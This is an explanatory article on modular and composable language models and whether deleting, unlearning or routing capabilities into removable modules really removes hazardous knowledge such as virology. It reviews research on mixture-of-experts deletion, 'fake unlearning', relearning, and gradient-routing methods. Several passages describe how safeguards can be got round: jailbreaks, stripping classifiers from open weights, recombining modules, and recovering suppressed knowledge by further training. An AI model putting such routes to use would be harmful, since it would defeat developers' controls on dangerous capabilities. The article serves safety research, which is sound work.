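# Safety of modular and composable AI models: adding, removing and recombining capabilities after release

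## What is a modular AI model, and why does its construction matter for safety?

A modular AI model is made of parts that people can train, switch off, delete or replace separately. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which continue a text by predicting what comes next, and the parts are groups of the numbers inside them. Engineers adopted modular designs because they save computing power and let one expensive model serve many purposes. The designs also interest safety researchers because, if all of a model's knowledge about making viruses more transmissible were in one part, its developer could remove that part and leave the rest working.

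Developers rarely want to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model entirely, because much of it is also useful. Virology helps a researcher design a vaccine and could help an attacker design a pathogen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), multiple developers have released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Current safeguards mostly act on a model's answers, whereas modular construction is meant to control what knowledge the model can draw on for each group of users.

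### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer does arithmetic on the vectors using numbers called parameters, or weights. A large model has billions of parameters.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two main parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions, so that a pronoun can pick up the noun it stands for. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position by itself. In its simplest form it computes

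FFN(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

where x is the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of parameters, and σ is a simple function that, in many models, sets negative values to zero. The values between the two matrices are the layer's hidden units, or neurons. The layer adds the result to x and passes the sum on. This addition is what makes it practical to take pieces out: with one of the added terms missing, the next layer still receives a vector of the right shape, and usually one it can work with.

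A model's parameters start with random values, which pretraining adjusts. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction for each next token with the actual token, and calculates which small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction. Together these changes make up the gradient (strictly, its negative). The program applies them and moves on to more text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model on about 5 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, then fine-tuned it into an assistant with about 600,000 example instructions and 61,000 comparisons between better and worse answers.

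Some developers offer hosted models, keeping the parameters on their own servers while users send text in and get text back. Others release open-weight models, publishing the parameters for anyone to download, run and change. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) of 2025 had open weights. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its inputs and outputs and correct mistakes after release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes downstream users' freedom to modify a model arbitrarily as the defining challenge of open weights.

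### Four ways to build a model from parts

A developer might want a general model with two optional modules, one for virology and one for coding. A virus laboratory would get both, a software company only the coding module, and the public neither. A module here is any set of parameters that the developer can switch off, delete, add or replace as a unit, and the core is the set of parameters that every version uses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls a version's set of capabilities its capability profile. Two optional modules allow four profiles, and each further module doubles the number.

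One way to build such a model is as a mixture of experts (MoE). In each layer, many small feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of the single large one, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. The idea of a gate that divides work among local experts goes back to 1991, as Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, recounts; running only the top few came later and made very large models affordable. The output of the layer is

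y = x + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the K experts with the highest scores,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight in the sum. The router computes a score sᵢ for every expert, in most open models with a single matrix multiplication, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes, keeps the K highest, and converts those scores into weights that add up to one:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with j running over the same K experts.

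If K is 2 and the top two scores are 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. Every other expert contributes nothing to that token and, in training, is not updated by it. Muennighoff and colleagues instead compute the weights over all the experts before dropping the low scorers, so their weights add up to less than one. Their model has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 at a time, so each token uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters. Kimi K2, a far larger open model, uses 8 out of 384. Some models also have shared experts that process every token; these are part of the core, as are the attention parts.

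To withdraw an expert, the developer blocks the router from choosing it, and the expert with the next-highest score takes its place. But the word "expert" is misleading, because nobody assigns subjects to the experts in an ordinary MoE. Developers push the router to spread work evenly because idle hardware is expensive, and Li warns that an even load does not show that the experts have specialised usefully. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) cites the original analysis of Mixtral, an early open MoE, which found that the choice of expert often followed syntax more than subject matter. An expert that specialises in virology would have to be trained for that deliberately, as experts are in FlexOlmo, an MoE to which separate data owners contribute experts trained on their own texts.

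Adapters are a lighter option, in which the developer leaves the general model as it is and trains a small set of extra weights, ΔW, that changes its behaviour when loaded. Where the general model uses a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + ΔW. In the common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), ΔW is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds almost 17 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 for it needs about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. The experiments in *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) include adapters of this rank on every matrix in the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. The virology adapter and the coding adapter would then be two small files next to one shared model, so it would be cheap to serve many profiles at once. Roland and colleagues doubt, though, that adapters can hold everything a model can learn in pretraining.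 Unloading an adapter restores the general model exactly, but it doesn't remove any virology the general model learned from the web, because that was never in the adapter.

Anyone with the files can also add ΔW into W permanently. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) does this repeatedly, merging each trained adapter into the weights before training the next. The result is an ordinary set of weights, with no visible sign of where the adapters were added.

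Folding in an adapter is the simplest case of merging, the combination of several trained models or adapters into one. The developer could fine-tune one copy of the general model on virology and another on code, and then mix their parameters number by number:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ stand for all the parameters of the two copies, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast merging with an ensemble, which runs several models and pools their predictions. A merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the models it was made from.

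Averaging models' parameters generally works only when the models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from separate random starts may therefore represent the same feature in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. Copies of one pretrained model inherit the same arrangement, and fine-tuning changes it only slightly. Song and Zheng treat this shared starting point as the most important condition for merging large language models. The shared starting point also makes task vectors meaningful. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's parameters and those of its base model, and people add it to or subtract it from other models in task-vector arithmetic.

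Unlike the other constructions, merging does not keep the parts separate in the finished model. This matters for safety because our developer then has no virology module to switch off. The most anyone can do is subtract a virology task vector, and that requires the original files.

The last construction adds blocks of neurons to the feed-forward part of each layer and reserves each block for one domain. The core network always runs, and the blocks are on or off:

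h = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(x), with m₁ = 1 for the core and every other mᵢ either 0 or 1.

This resembles the formula for a mixture of experts, but there is no router. Whoever sets up the deployment fixes the switches once, and they stay the same for every token. For the public version of the running example, the developer sets the virology and coding switches to 0 or deletes those blocks from the file. GRAM, a pretraining method from researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, builds models of this kind by gradient routing, a way of controlling which parameters may learn from which data.

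Some of these constructions are more common than others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Adapters and similarly light forms of fine-tuning accounted for 8.8% of downloads in 2025, MoE models for 1.6% and merged models for 1.3%. The MoE figure probably understates their importance, because the median downloaded model had only about 400 million parameters and top-end models are far larger. Reserved neuron blocks are still a research design, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

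### Absent, suppressed and refused

If the public version of the model gives no useful answer to a question about altering a virus, any of three different conditions could be the cause, and people often confuse them.

A model may lack certain knowledge because the developer left the relevant material out of its training data, which is the aim of data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues use a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and, in the fuller version of their method, a small classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to drop. Filtering is laborious and produces one model with one set of capabilities. If virology was filtered out, a laboratory that needs a model with that knowledge needs a second pretraining run. The filtered model can also still use a virology paper that a user pastes into the conversation.

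The knowledge may be suppressed. Unlearning starts from a finished model and changes its weights so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The method of Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, trains the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L(forget) + α L(retain)

The forget term pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text away from their old values, the retain term keeps its activations on ordinary text in place, and α sets the balance between the two. If this works, the model answers like a novice, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. Fine-tuning may have added only a thin "wrapper" over the surviving capabilities, a description that O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier work.

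Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but the model keeps its knowledge, and a user who finds the right phrasing, called a jailbreak, can still get at it. Many developers also add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that neither safeguard changes what the model has stored. If the weights are open, a person who runs a downloaded copy can also leave the classifiers out.

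Further training helps distinguish a model that never learned a subject from one whose knowledge is suppressed. The first should need about as much training as any other model new to the subject, whereas the second may need only a little. The return of removed knowledge through further training is called relearning. Anyone with enough text and computing power can still teach virology to a model that never learned it, but the absence of that knowledge can force an attacker to do roughly the full amount of training.

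### How researchers measure hazardous knowledge

The usual test of a model's hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so blind guessing gets 25% right. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, so the questions cover precursor research, related topics and components of that knowledge. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

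O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions. A model could therefore score well above the 25% expected from chance without knowing any virology. To fix this, they removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

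WMDP detects some of the three conditions better than others. Standard scoring uses whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable, not the text it writes, so a model that refuses in conversation can still score high. Absent and suppressed knowledge can both produce a score near 25%, so a low WMDP score alone is weak evidence of removal and needs a relearning test beside it.

### The hope and the two worries

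Deleting a module is meant to achieve the same result as data filtering without a second training run. In Anthropic's virology example, the knowledge collects in one module during training, the developer deletes the module, "and the capability goes with it". The laboratory keeps its copy intact. Li and colleagues had already proposed using unlearning in a similar way, with a reduced model for everyday users and an unrestricted one for approved virologists and security professionals. Modules would let developers produce both models from a single set of weights.

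One worry is that the capability also exists outside the module meant to contain it. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the attention layers and any shared experts process and learn from every token about viruses, whichever experts the router selects. Labels are also imperfect, so some virology will reach the core through news reports and general biology textbooks. Better labelling may not be enough, because much of a virologist's work is cell biology, statistics and careful reading, all of which the core needs for harmless work. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

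The other worry is that someone reassembles the parts without the safeguards. A module distributed as a file can end up in a model that never had refusal training. An outsider can also average a carefully trained model with a carelessly trained one. *Model Merging* (2026) points out that people can merge models on consumer hardware, sometimes by choosing only the mixing proportions. This kind of recombination is routine. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 documented derivatives of a single IBM base model, spread over several generations.

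How serious this second worry is depends on who holds the weights. On a hosted model, the developer decides which modules load for which customer, and an outsider has to get around that control. With open weights, anyone can turn on a virology module that is merely switched off in the published file by editing one line. If the developer deleted the module before publication, an outsider has to find a copy or train a replacement, and the strength of the protection depends on how hard that is.

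## Does deleting a module delete the capability?

Deleting a module removes its parameters, but whether it also removes the capability depends on what the remaining parameters can do. The developers of most modular models have not tried to keep the capability out of those parameters. Suppose a developer wants to remove virology knowledge from an ordinary MoE, finds the experts that virology text activates most, and deletes them. The model may still retain much of its virology knowledge, for several reasons that can apply at once.

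### How a capability survives deletion

Other parts of the model may store the same knowledge as the deleted module. Training a model to predict text does not require it to keep each fact in one place, and developers of MoE models deliberately spread tokens over many experts. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, set the outputs of OLMoE's highest-weighted experts to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. At the five early and middle layers they tested, zeroing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, which means that the model's probability for the correct token typically fell by about 8% at most. At the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431 nats, which corresponds to a fall of about 35%.

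These are averages over Wikipedia text, and they could be small even if the model had completely lost some rare facts, including facts about virology. A developer who removes an expert and sees that the model works as before has learned little about what that expert held.

Finding the right experts to delete is also hard. Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts matter, such as how often the router picks an expert. For five layers in each of three models, they compared the damage from removing the highest-ranked active expert with that from removing the lowest-ranked one. None of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer reliably predicted which removal would do more damage. They computed the statistics over general text, so statistics computed over virology text might work better, but a developer would have to check this by deleting the experts.

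*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) found that experts' contributions were more uneven in another MoE model. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic, about 27% of the total, lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-contributing expert did about as much damage. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero, so deleting enough experts can destroy a capability. However, one expert in the first layer contributed heavily in every domain, and the model performed about as well when all the other experts in that layer were removed. A score of zero on arithmetic may therefore mean that the model has lost most of its other abilities too.

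A capability can also depend on general skills that the core needs for harmless work, and the virology module then holds only the specialised part. Deleting the module stops the model from recalling certain facts, but the model can still work out some of the answers by reasoning, and a model with a stronger core can probably work out more.

When an expert is deleted from a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the router uses the next-highest-scoring expert instead. If the router picks two experts per token and the top three scores are 2, 1 and 0.5, deleting the top expert means the other two run, with weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. The replacement receives the same vector the deleted expert would have received, and if the two learned overlapping things, it may do the job fairly well. Engmann and colleagues silenced experts without letting the router replace them, so a real deletion could do even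 less damage than they measured.

The layers after a deleted part can partly make up for its absence without further training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences, such as one about which sport an athlete plays. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on an unrelated prompt, a later attention layer contributed more to the right answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less.

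Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found that the rest of a model can compensate for the removal of a single attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. They saw this in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Possibly 30% of the repair occurs because the model rescales its final vector to a standard size, so removing one contribution enlarges the others. The repair is usually incomplete, and its size varies a lot from token to token.

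Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a related effect in intact models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of the seven model families they studied, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added, with stronger reversals for stronger additions. If a deletion weakens one layer's output, the next layer should therefore reverse less, which would offset part of the loss.

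None of these three experiments deleted experts, and compensation can't recreate a fact that the model stored nowhere else. But with compensation, a backup too weak to notice in the intact model can matter more once the main copy is gone. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), removing ordinary experts did not by itself remove a model's hazardous biology knowledge, but removing the same number of experts built to hold that knowledge did.

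### FlexOlmo: removing an owner's data

FlexOlmo's builders can promise something exact about deleting data, but not about deleting capabilities. In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner takes a copy of this model and adds a second expert beside the original feed-forward network in every layer. The owner trains the new expert and its row of router weights on private text, while the original network, which serves as the public expert, and the attention layers stay frozen. Because all the owners train against the same frozen model, their experts can work together without any joint training.

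For a token with vector x, the router prefers owner i's expert to the public one when

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r(pub) · x

Here rᵢ is the owner's router row and r(pub) is the public expert's. The constant bᵢ is negative, which makes the router less likely to choose an expert that wasn't trained alongside the other owners' experts. The developer assembles the full model by stacking the rows into one matrix, and removes an owner by deleting that owner's expert and row. The largest version combines the public expert with seven others, which Shi and colleagues trained on simulated private collections of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Four of the eight experts process each token.

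Shi and colleagues say that removing a module guarantees the complete removal of its data. No other expert was trained on that owner's text, so what remains is essentially the model that would have existed if the owner had never taken part. An optional last step weakens the guarantee slightly because it tunes all the router rows on public documents that a classifier picked for their resemblance to each owner's text. The choice of documents can leave a faint trace of an owner's data in the other rows.

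This promise is the right one for a newspaper whose licence agreement has run out. A developer worried about virology needs a different one, because a model can learn the same skill from text from other sources. Shi and colleagues' test scores show how much removing data can differ from removing an ability. The specialist in each row of the table is a separate model trained further on that row's collection alone.

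| Test | Public data only | Specialist alone | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry writing | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |

On code, the public-only model scores 1.1 and the combined model scores 17.2, so nearly all of the ability came from the added experts. On news, the public-only model scores 76.0 against 80.7, or 94% of the combined score, even though the researchers had used a classifier to remove news articles from the public text. If writing news were the hazardous capability, deleting all seven added experts would leave almost all of it in place. Part of the difference between code and news probably comes from the tests, because a language model grades the news stories and a generally fluent writer can do well at that, while a coding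 problem requires a working program.

The public-only model is also only a proxy for a model with one expert deleted, since it lacks all seven, and the remaining experts might supply some of the missing ability. There is good reason to expect this for code, because the mathematics specialist scored 15.8 on the code tests, three quarters of the code specialist's score, without training on the code collection. A FlexOlmo without its code expert might therefore keep much of its coding ability, even though the public-only model's score of 1.1 suggests it would keep almost none. Similarly, deleting a virology module could leave much of the capability in place if the model kept a module for immunology or general medicine.

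Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert. Performance on news writing dropped, while unrelated tasks were largely unaffected. This is encouraging for an owner who wants to withdraw an expert without making the model worse for everyone else, but the public model was already strong on news, so there was little ability to lose. Deleting the code expert while keeping the mathematics expert would have been a harder test.

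They also tested whether an outsider could extract the private text. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and sampled ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They chose mathematics because the expert had trained on that data three times, which makes memorisation more likely. The extraction rate was 1.6% for the mathematics specialist alone and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included. The public-only model had never seen the collection but reached 0.1%, apparently because some texts are easy to predict from their openings.

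The public-only model is a better proxy for extraction than for ability, because the other owners' experts had not trained on these documents either. Deleting the mathematics expert should bring the extraction rate down to roughly 0.1%. But the specialist from which fewer than 2% of the documents were extracted still scored 53.1 on mathematics. It had learned the skill while memorising very little of the text, so a low extraction rate, before or after a deletion, does not measure ability.

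### EMO: are the kept experts enough, or are the dropped ones needed?

In FlexOlmo, people decide where one expert's subject ends and another's begins. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, let the divisions form during training. They relied on the fact that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject. For each document, the router first averages its preferences over all the tokens:

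p̄(i) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(i)

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ(i) is the router's probability for expert i at token t. The d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool, and every token in the document has to choose its experts from that pool. The value of d varies at random between documents, so that the finished model works with groups of different sizes. EMO has 128 experts per layer, one of which processes every token, and it uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters at a time. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens, and trained a standard MoE of the same size on the same data for comparison.

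Without any labels, EMO's routing formed groups for recognisable subjects such as health, US politics, and film and music. The standard model's groups follow features such as prepositions and definite articles. According to *EMO* (2026), the announcement by Ai2, the research institute behind the model, EMO would send almost every token of a health article to the health group, whereas the standard model would group the article with any text that often uses words like "the" or "your".

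To use EMO for one subject, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts on sample questions and kept only the highest-ranked ones in each layer. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered performance by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The same cuts lowered the standard MoE's performance by about 10 and 15 points. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the full EMO model got 42.8% right. The average over subjects was 41.4% with 32 experts per layer, 39.9% with 16 and 36.1% with 8. One sample question with a few worked examples was enough to choose a good set of experts.

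These results show that a small group of experts is enough to handle its subject. A developer who wants to delete virology needs evidence that the model fails at virology without the group. If 32 experts suffice for biology, some of the other 96 may suffice too. Wang and colleagues tested the experts they kept for each subject, but did not test how well the rest of the model handled that subject.

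Several other findings by Wang and colleagues make it more likely that deleting EMO's experts would remove its ability in their subject. When they kept experts at random, performance quickly fell towards chance as the groups shrank, so it matters which experts are kept. The sets of experts used for different subjects are also much less similar in EMO than in the standard model. On miscellaneous questions that belong to no one subject, EMO's small groups of experts did worse than small models trained from scratch, which Wang and colleagues take as concrete evidence that EMO's abilities are localised.

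But a small random group of experts is a poor guide to what the model could do after losing one subject, because the model would still have most of its experts. EMO's routing also shows little separation by subject in the early layers, and a deletion would leave the attention layers and the always-active expert in place.

Wang and colleagues propose withholding biomedical experts as a possible future use of the design. A first test would be fairly easy to run, since Ai2 has released both EMO and the standard model. A researcher could rank the experts on virology questions, delete the top 32 in each layer, and measure the model's remaining performance on virology and on everything else, with a random deletion of the same size as a control. The main obstacle is that EMO is weak. It scores 42.8% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, so its score has limited room to fall and a convincing test would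 need a stronger model.

### Unlearning inside one expert

A developer who needs to keep an expert might try to unlearn the hazardous knowledge inside it. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *SEUF* (2024) that ordinary unlearning works badly on MoE models. One of the four methods they tried, gradient ascent, trains a model to get worse at predicting hazardous text. On Qwen1.5-MoE, it lowered the score on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, from 41.9% to 29.5%, but also lowered the MMLU score from 59.8% to 33.9%.

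Routing was the cause. When a text concerns a narrow topic, about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the other MoE in the study, handle most of its tokens. As unlearning went on, the router gradually replaced these with experts that held none of the target knowledge. The training loss fell, which looked like success, but the original experts kept their hazardous knowledge because the text no longer reached them, and the unlearning damaged their replacements instead. Zhuang and colleagues call this "fake unlearning". It happens even if the developer freezes the router, because unlearning changes the vectors from the layer below that the router uses to choose experts.

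Their remedy, SEUF, is to choose one expert and hold the router to it. They run hazardous text through the model, average the weight that the router gives each expert, and pick the expert with the highest average. Then they train only that expert and its router, minimising

L = L(forget) + λ L(retain) + α ‖g − a‖²

The first two terms are standard in unlearning. The third grows if the router shifts weight away from the chosen expert. Here, g is the list of weights that the router gives to the experts in that layer, and a is a list with 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. With the unlearning method from the WMDP paper alone, Qwen scored 26.1% on WMDP and 35.6% on MMLU. Adding SEUF, which changed only 0.06% of the model's parameters, gave 25.4% and 53.5%.

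The drop in WMDP scores after altering one expert doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge was stored there. Zhuang and colleagues also tried unlearning in a randomly chosen expert. On Qwen this worked much less well, leaving WMDP at 35.1%. On DeepSeek it lowered WMDP to 27.2%, slightly below the 28.6% that SEUF reached with its selected expert. In both cases the experts in every other layer kept their original weights. A likelier explanation is that the altered expert garbles hazardous text as it passes through, so later layers can't use the knowledge they contain. In that case the knowledge is suppressed, but most of it is still in the model.

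Zhuang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get around the unlearning with optimised prompts. On a different benchmark, RWKU, 400 such prompts recovered nothing, and the score for the forgotten material stayed at 0.01. But prompts don't change the weights, so this test doesn't show whether a little further training would bring the knowledge back.

SEUF also gives a measure of entanglement. In DeepSeek, unlearning in the single best expert lowered the WMDP score to about 25% and left MMLU at 51.0%. When the researchers included four shared experts, MMLU fell to 35.5% for about the same WMDP score. Shared experts hold common knowledge, so trying to remove hazardous material from them also damages the rest of the model.

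### Planting facts to see whether unlearning finds them

Nobody knows where Qwen stores its knowledge of virology, so nobody can directly check whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. A researcher could use another method to locate the knowledge, but that would only show whether the two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing where the facts would be stored before the model learned them.

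The researchers took open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and continued training them on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal details, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, for 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. They then used several unlearning methods to try to remove facts about three of the groups and keep facts about the other three.

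The researchers scored each method by how well its changes to the weights distinguished those holding the unwanted facts from the others. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a random weight holding the facts ranks above a random weight that doesn't. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, got 0.515. A simple method, for which the researchers had specified where to look, got 0.915. Yet SimNPO was nearly as good at stopping the model from giving out the addresses, so testing the model's answers alone would barely have distinguished the two methods.

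The difference appeared after further training. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on details about other fictional people, then asked up to 200 times for the details the models should have forgotten. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, two methods that try to locate knowledge before editing it, leaked a large share of the email addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the method with the known location leaked the fewest. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO did as well as the method with the known location, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

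An invented email address is about as easy a target as unlearning can have, because almost nothing else in the model depends on it. Virology is harder because it overlaps with much of biology and no one has identified the weights that hold it. If current methods can't find isolated facts, they are unlikely to find a whole field of science. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine what the model memorises to chosen parameters or modules from the start.

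## Can training confine a capability to a removable module?

To confine virology to a module from the start, developers need a training method that makes the module learn the content of virology papers while the core learns everything else. Researchers have been developing such methods since 2021. With a recent one, in models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting the module removes a subject about as well as leaving that subject out of the training data.

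### One expert per subject

An early approach gave each subject its own expert. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced each feed-forward network in a language model with eight experts, one for each collection of text, such as medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. During training, a document's label determined which expert processed it and learned from it.

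To test removal, Gururangan and colleagues switched off one expert, let the other seven handle its subject, and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. In their smallest model, perplexity on the removed subject rose from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, while models that had never trained on the subject averaged 30.6. On medical papers it rose from 12.4 to 18.6, compared with 21.9 for the model that had never trained on them, so some medical knowledge had survived outside the medical expert. The attention layers and the embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input) had learned from every document. The researchers warn that removing an expert therefore does not guarantee forgetting.

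DEMix also has no feed-forward network that all subjects share, so each expert has to learn grammar and common knowledge from its own collection. This works if the collection has billions of tokens but not if it is a small set of virology papers. Missing labels are also a problem, because a virology paper that isn't labelled as virology trains an expert that the developer intends to keep.

### Gradient routing and absorption

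Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let every part of the model contribute to every prediction and restricted only which parts learn from it. Gradient routing leaves the predictions alone and blocks some of the gradient. If a is the output of a neuron and m is a number between 0 and 1, the program replaces a with

x = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The value of x is always a, so the prediction doesn't change. If m is 0, though, the text cannot update the parameters through that neuron. The developer chooses m separately for each neuron and each kind of text.

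To make a capability removable, Cloud and colleagues use gradient routing. They add extra neurons to a model, route the gradient from unwanted text mainly to those neurons during training, and delete them afterwards. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmless text then repair some of the damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, treating the fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland as unwanted. When all the unwanted stories were labelled, a model trained with those stories filtered out resisted retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew as they routed more data.

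When labels are missing, filtering fails because the model learns from every unwanted story that the filter lets through. Cloud and colleagues attribute the success of gradient routing to an effect they call absorption. The labelled stories build up useful features in the extra neurons. Those neurons also run on unlabelled stories about forests and already help to predict them. The remaining error is small, so the rest of the model has little left to learn.

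The gradient of the loss supports this. For the score of the correct next token, the gradient is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If p would be 0.1 without the extra neurons and is 0.9 with them, they reduce the gradient passed back to the whole network from 0.9 to 0.1 in size. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) describes this as a lack of pressure to store dangerous knowledge twice. Some of the remaining gradient still reaches the core. DEMix doesn't get this benefit, because its expert for unwanted text isn't running when another expert processes an unlabelled document. In the story test, it failed unless every label was present.

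Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. After a short repair and some retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The virology figure hardly changed when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the neurons had absorbed more than those words. But the model was still far from ignorant of virology, since an increase of 0.18 nats typically lowers the probability of the correct token by only about 17%.

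### SGTM: masks for labelled and unlabelled text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserve one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject, and treat each text according to its label:

| Training text | Reserved parameters while predicting | Parameters that learn |
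|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Reserved only |
| Labelled as harmless | Off | All others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The rest of the model has already learned to work without those parameters by training on the harmless texts. SGTM computes the full gradient before applying the mask, which discards the part that belongs to parameters outside the reserved set. The earlier method, by Cloud and colleagues, blocks the gradient partway through the network, which distorts the updates to other layers and still lets unwanted text change some weights outside the target neurons.

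Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With 1% of it unlabelled, SGTM left the model almost as bad at Spanish as a perfect filter would have. A filter that missed the same 1% removed much less of the model's Spanish ability. However, the SGTM model was only about as good at English as that filtered model had been 80% of the way through its training.

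They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the parameters that remain after deletion. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After its reserved parameters were removed, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

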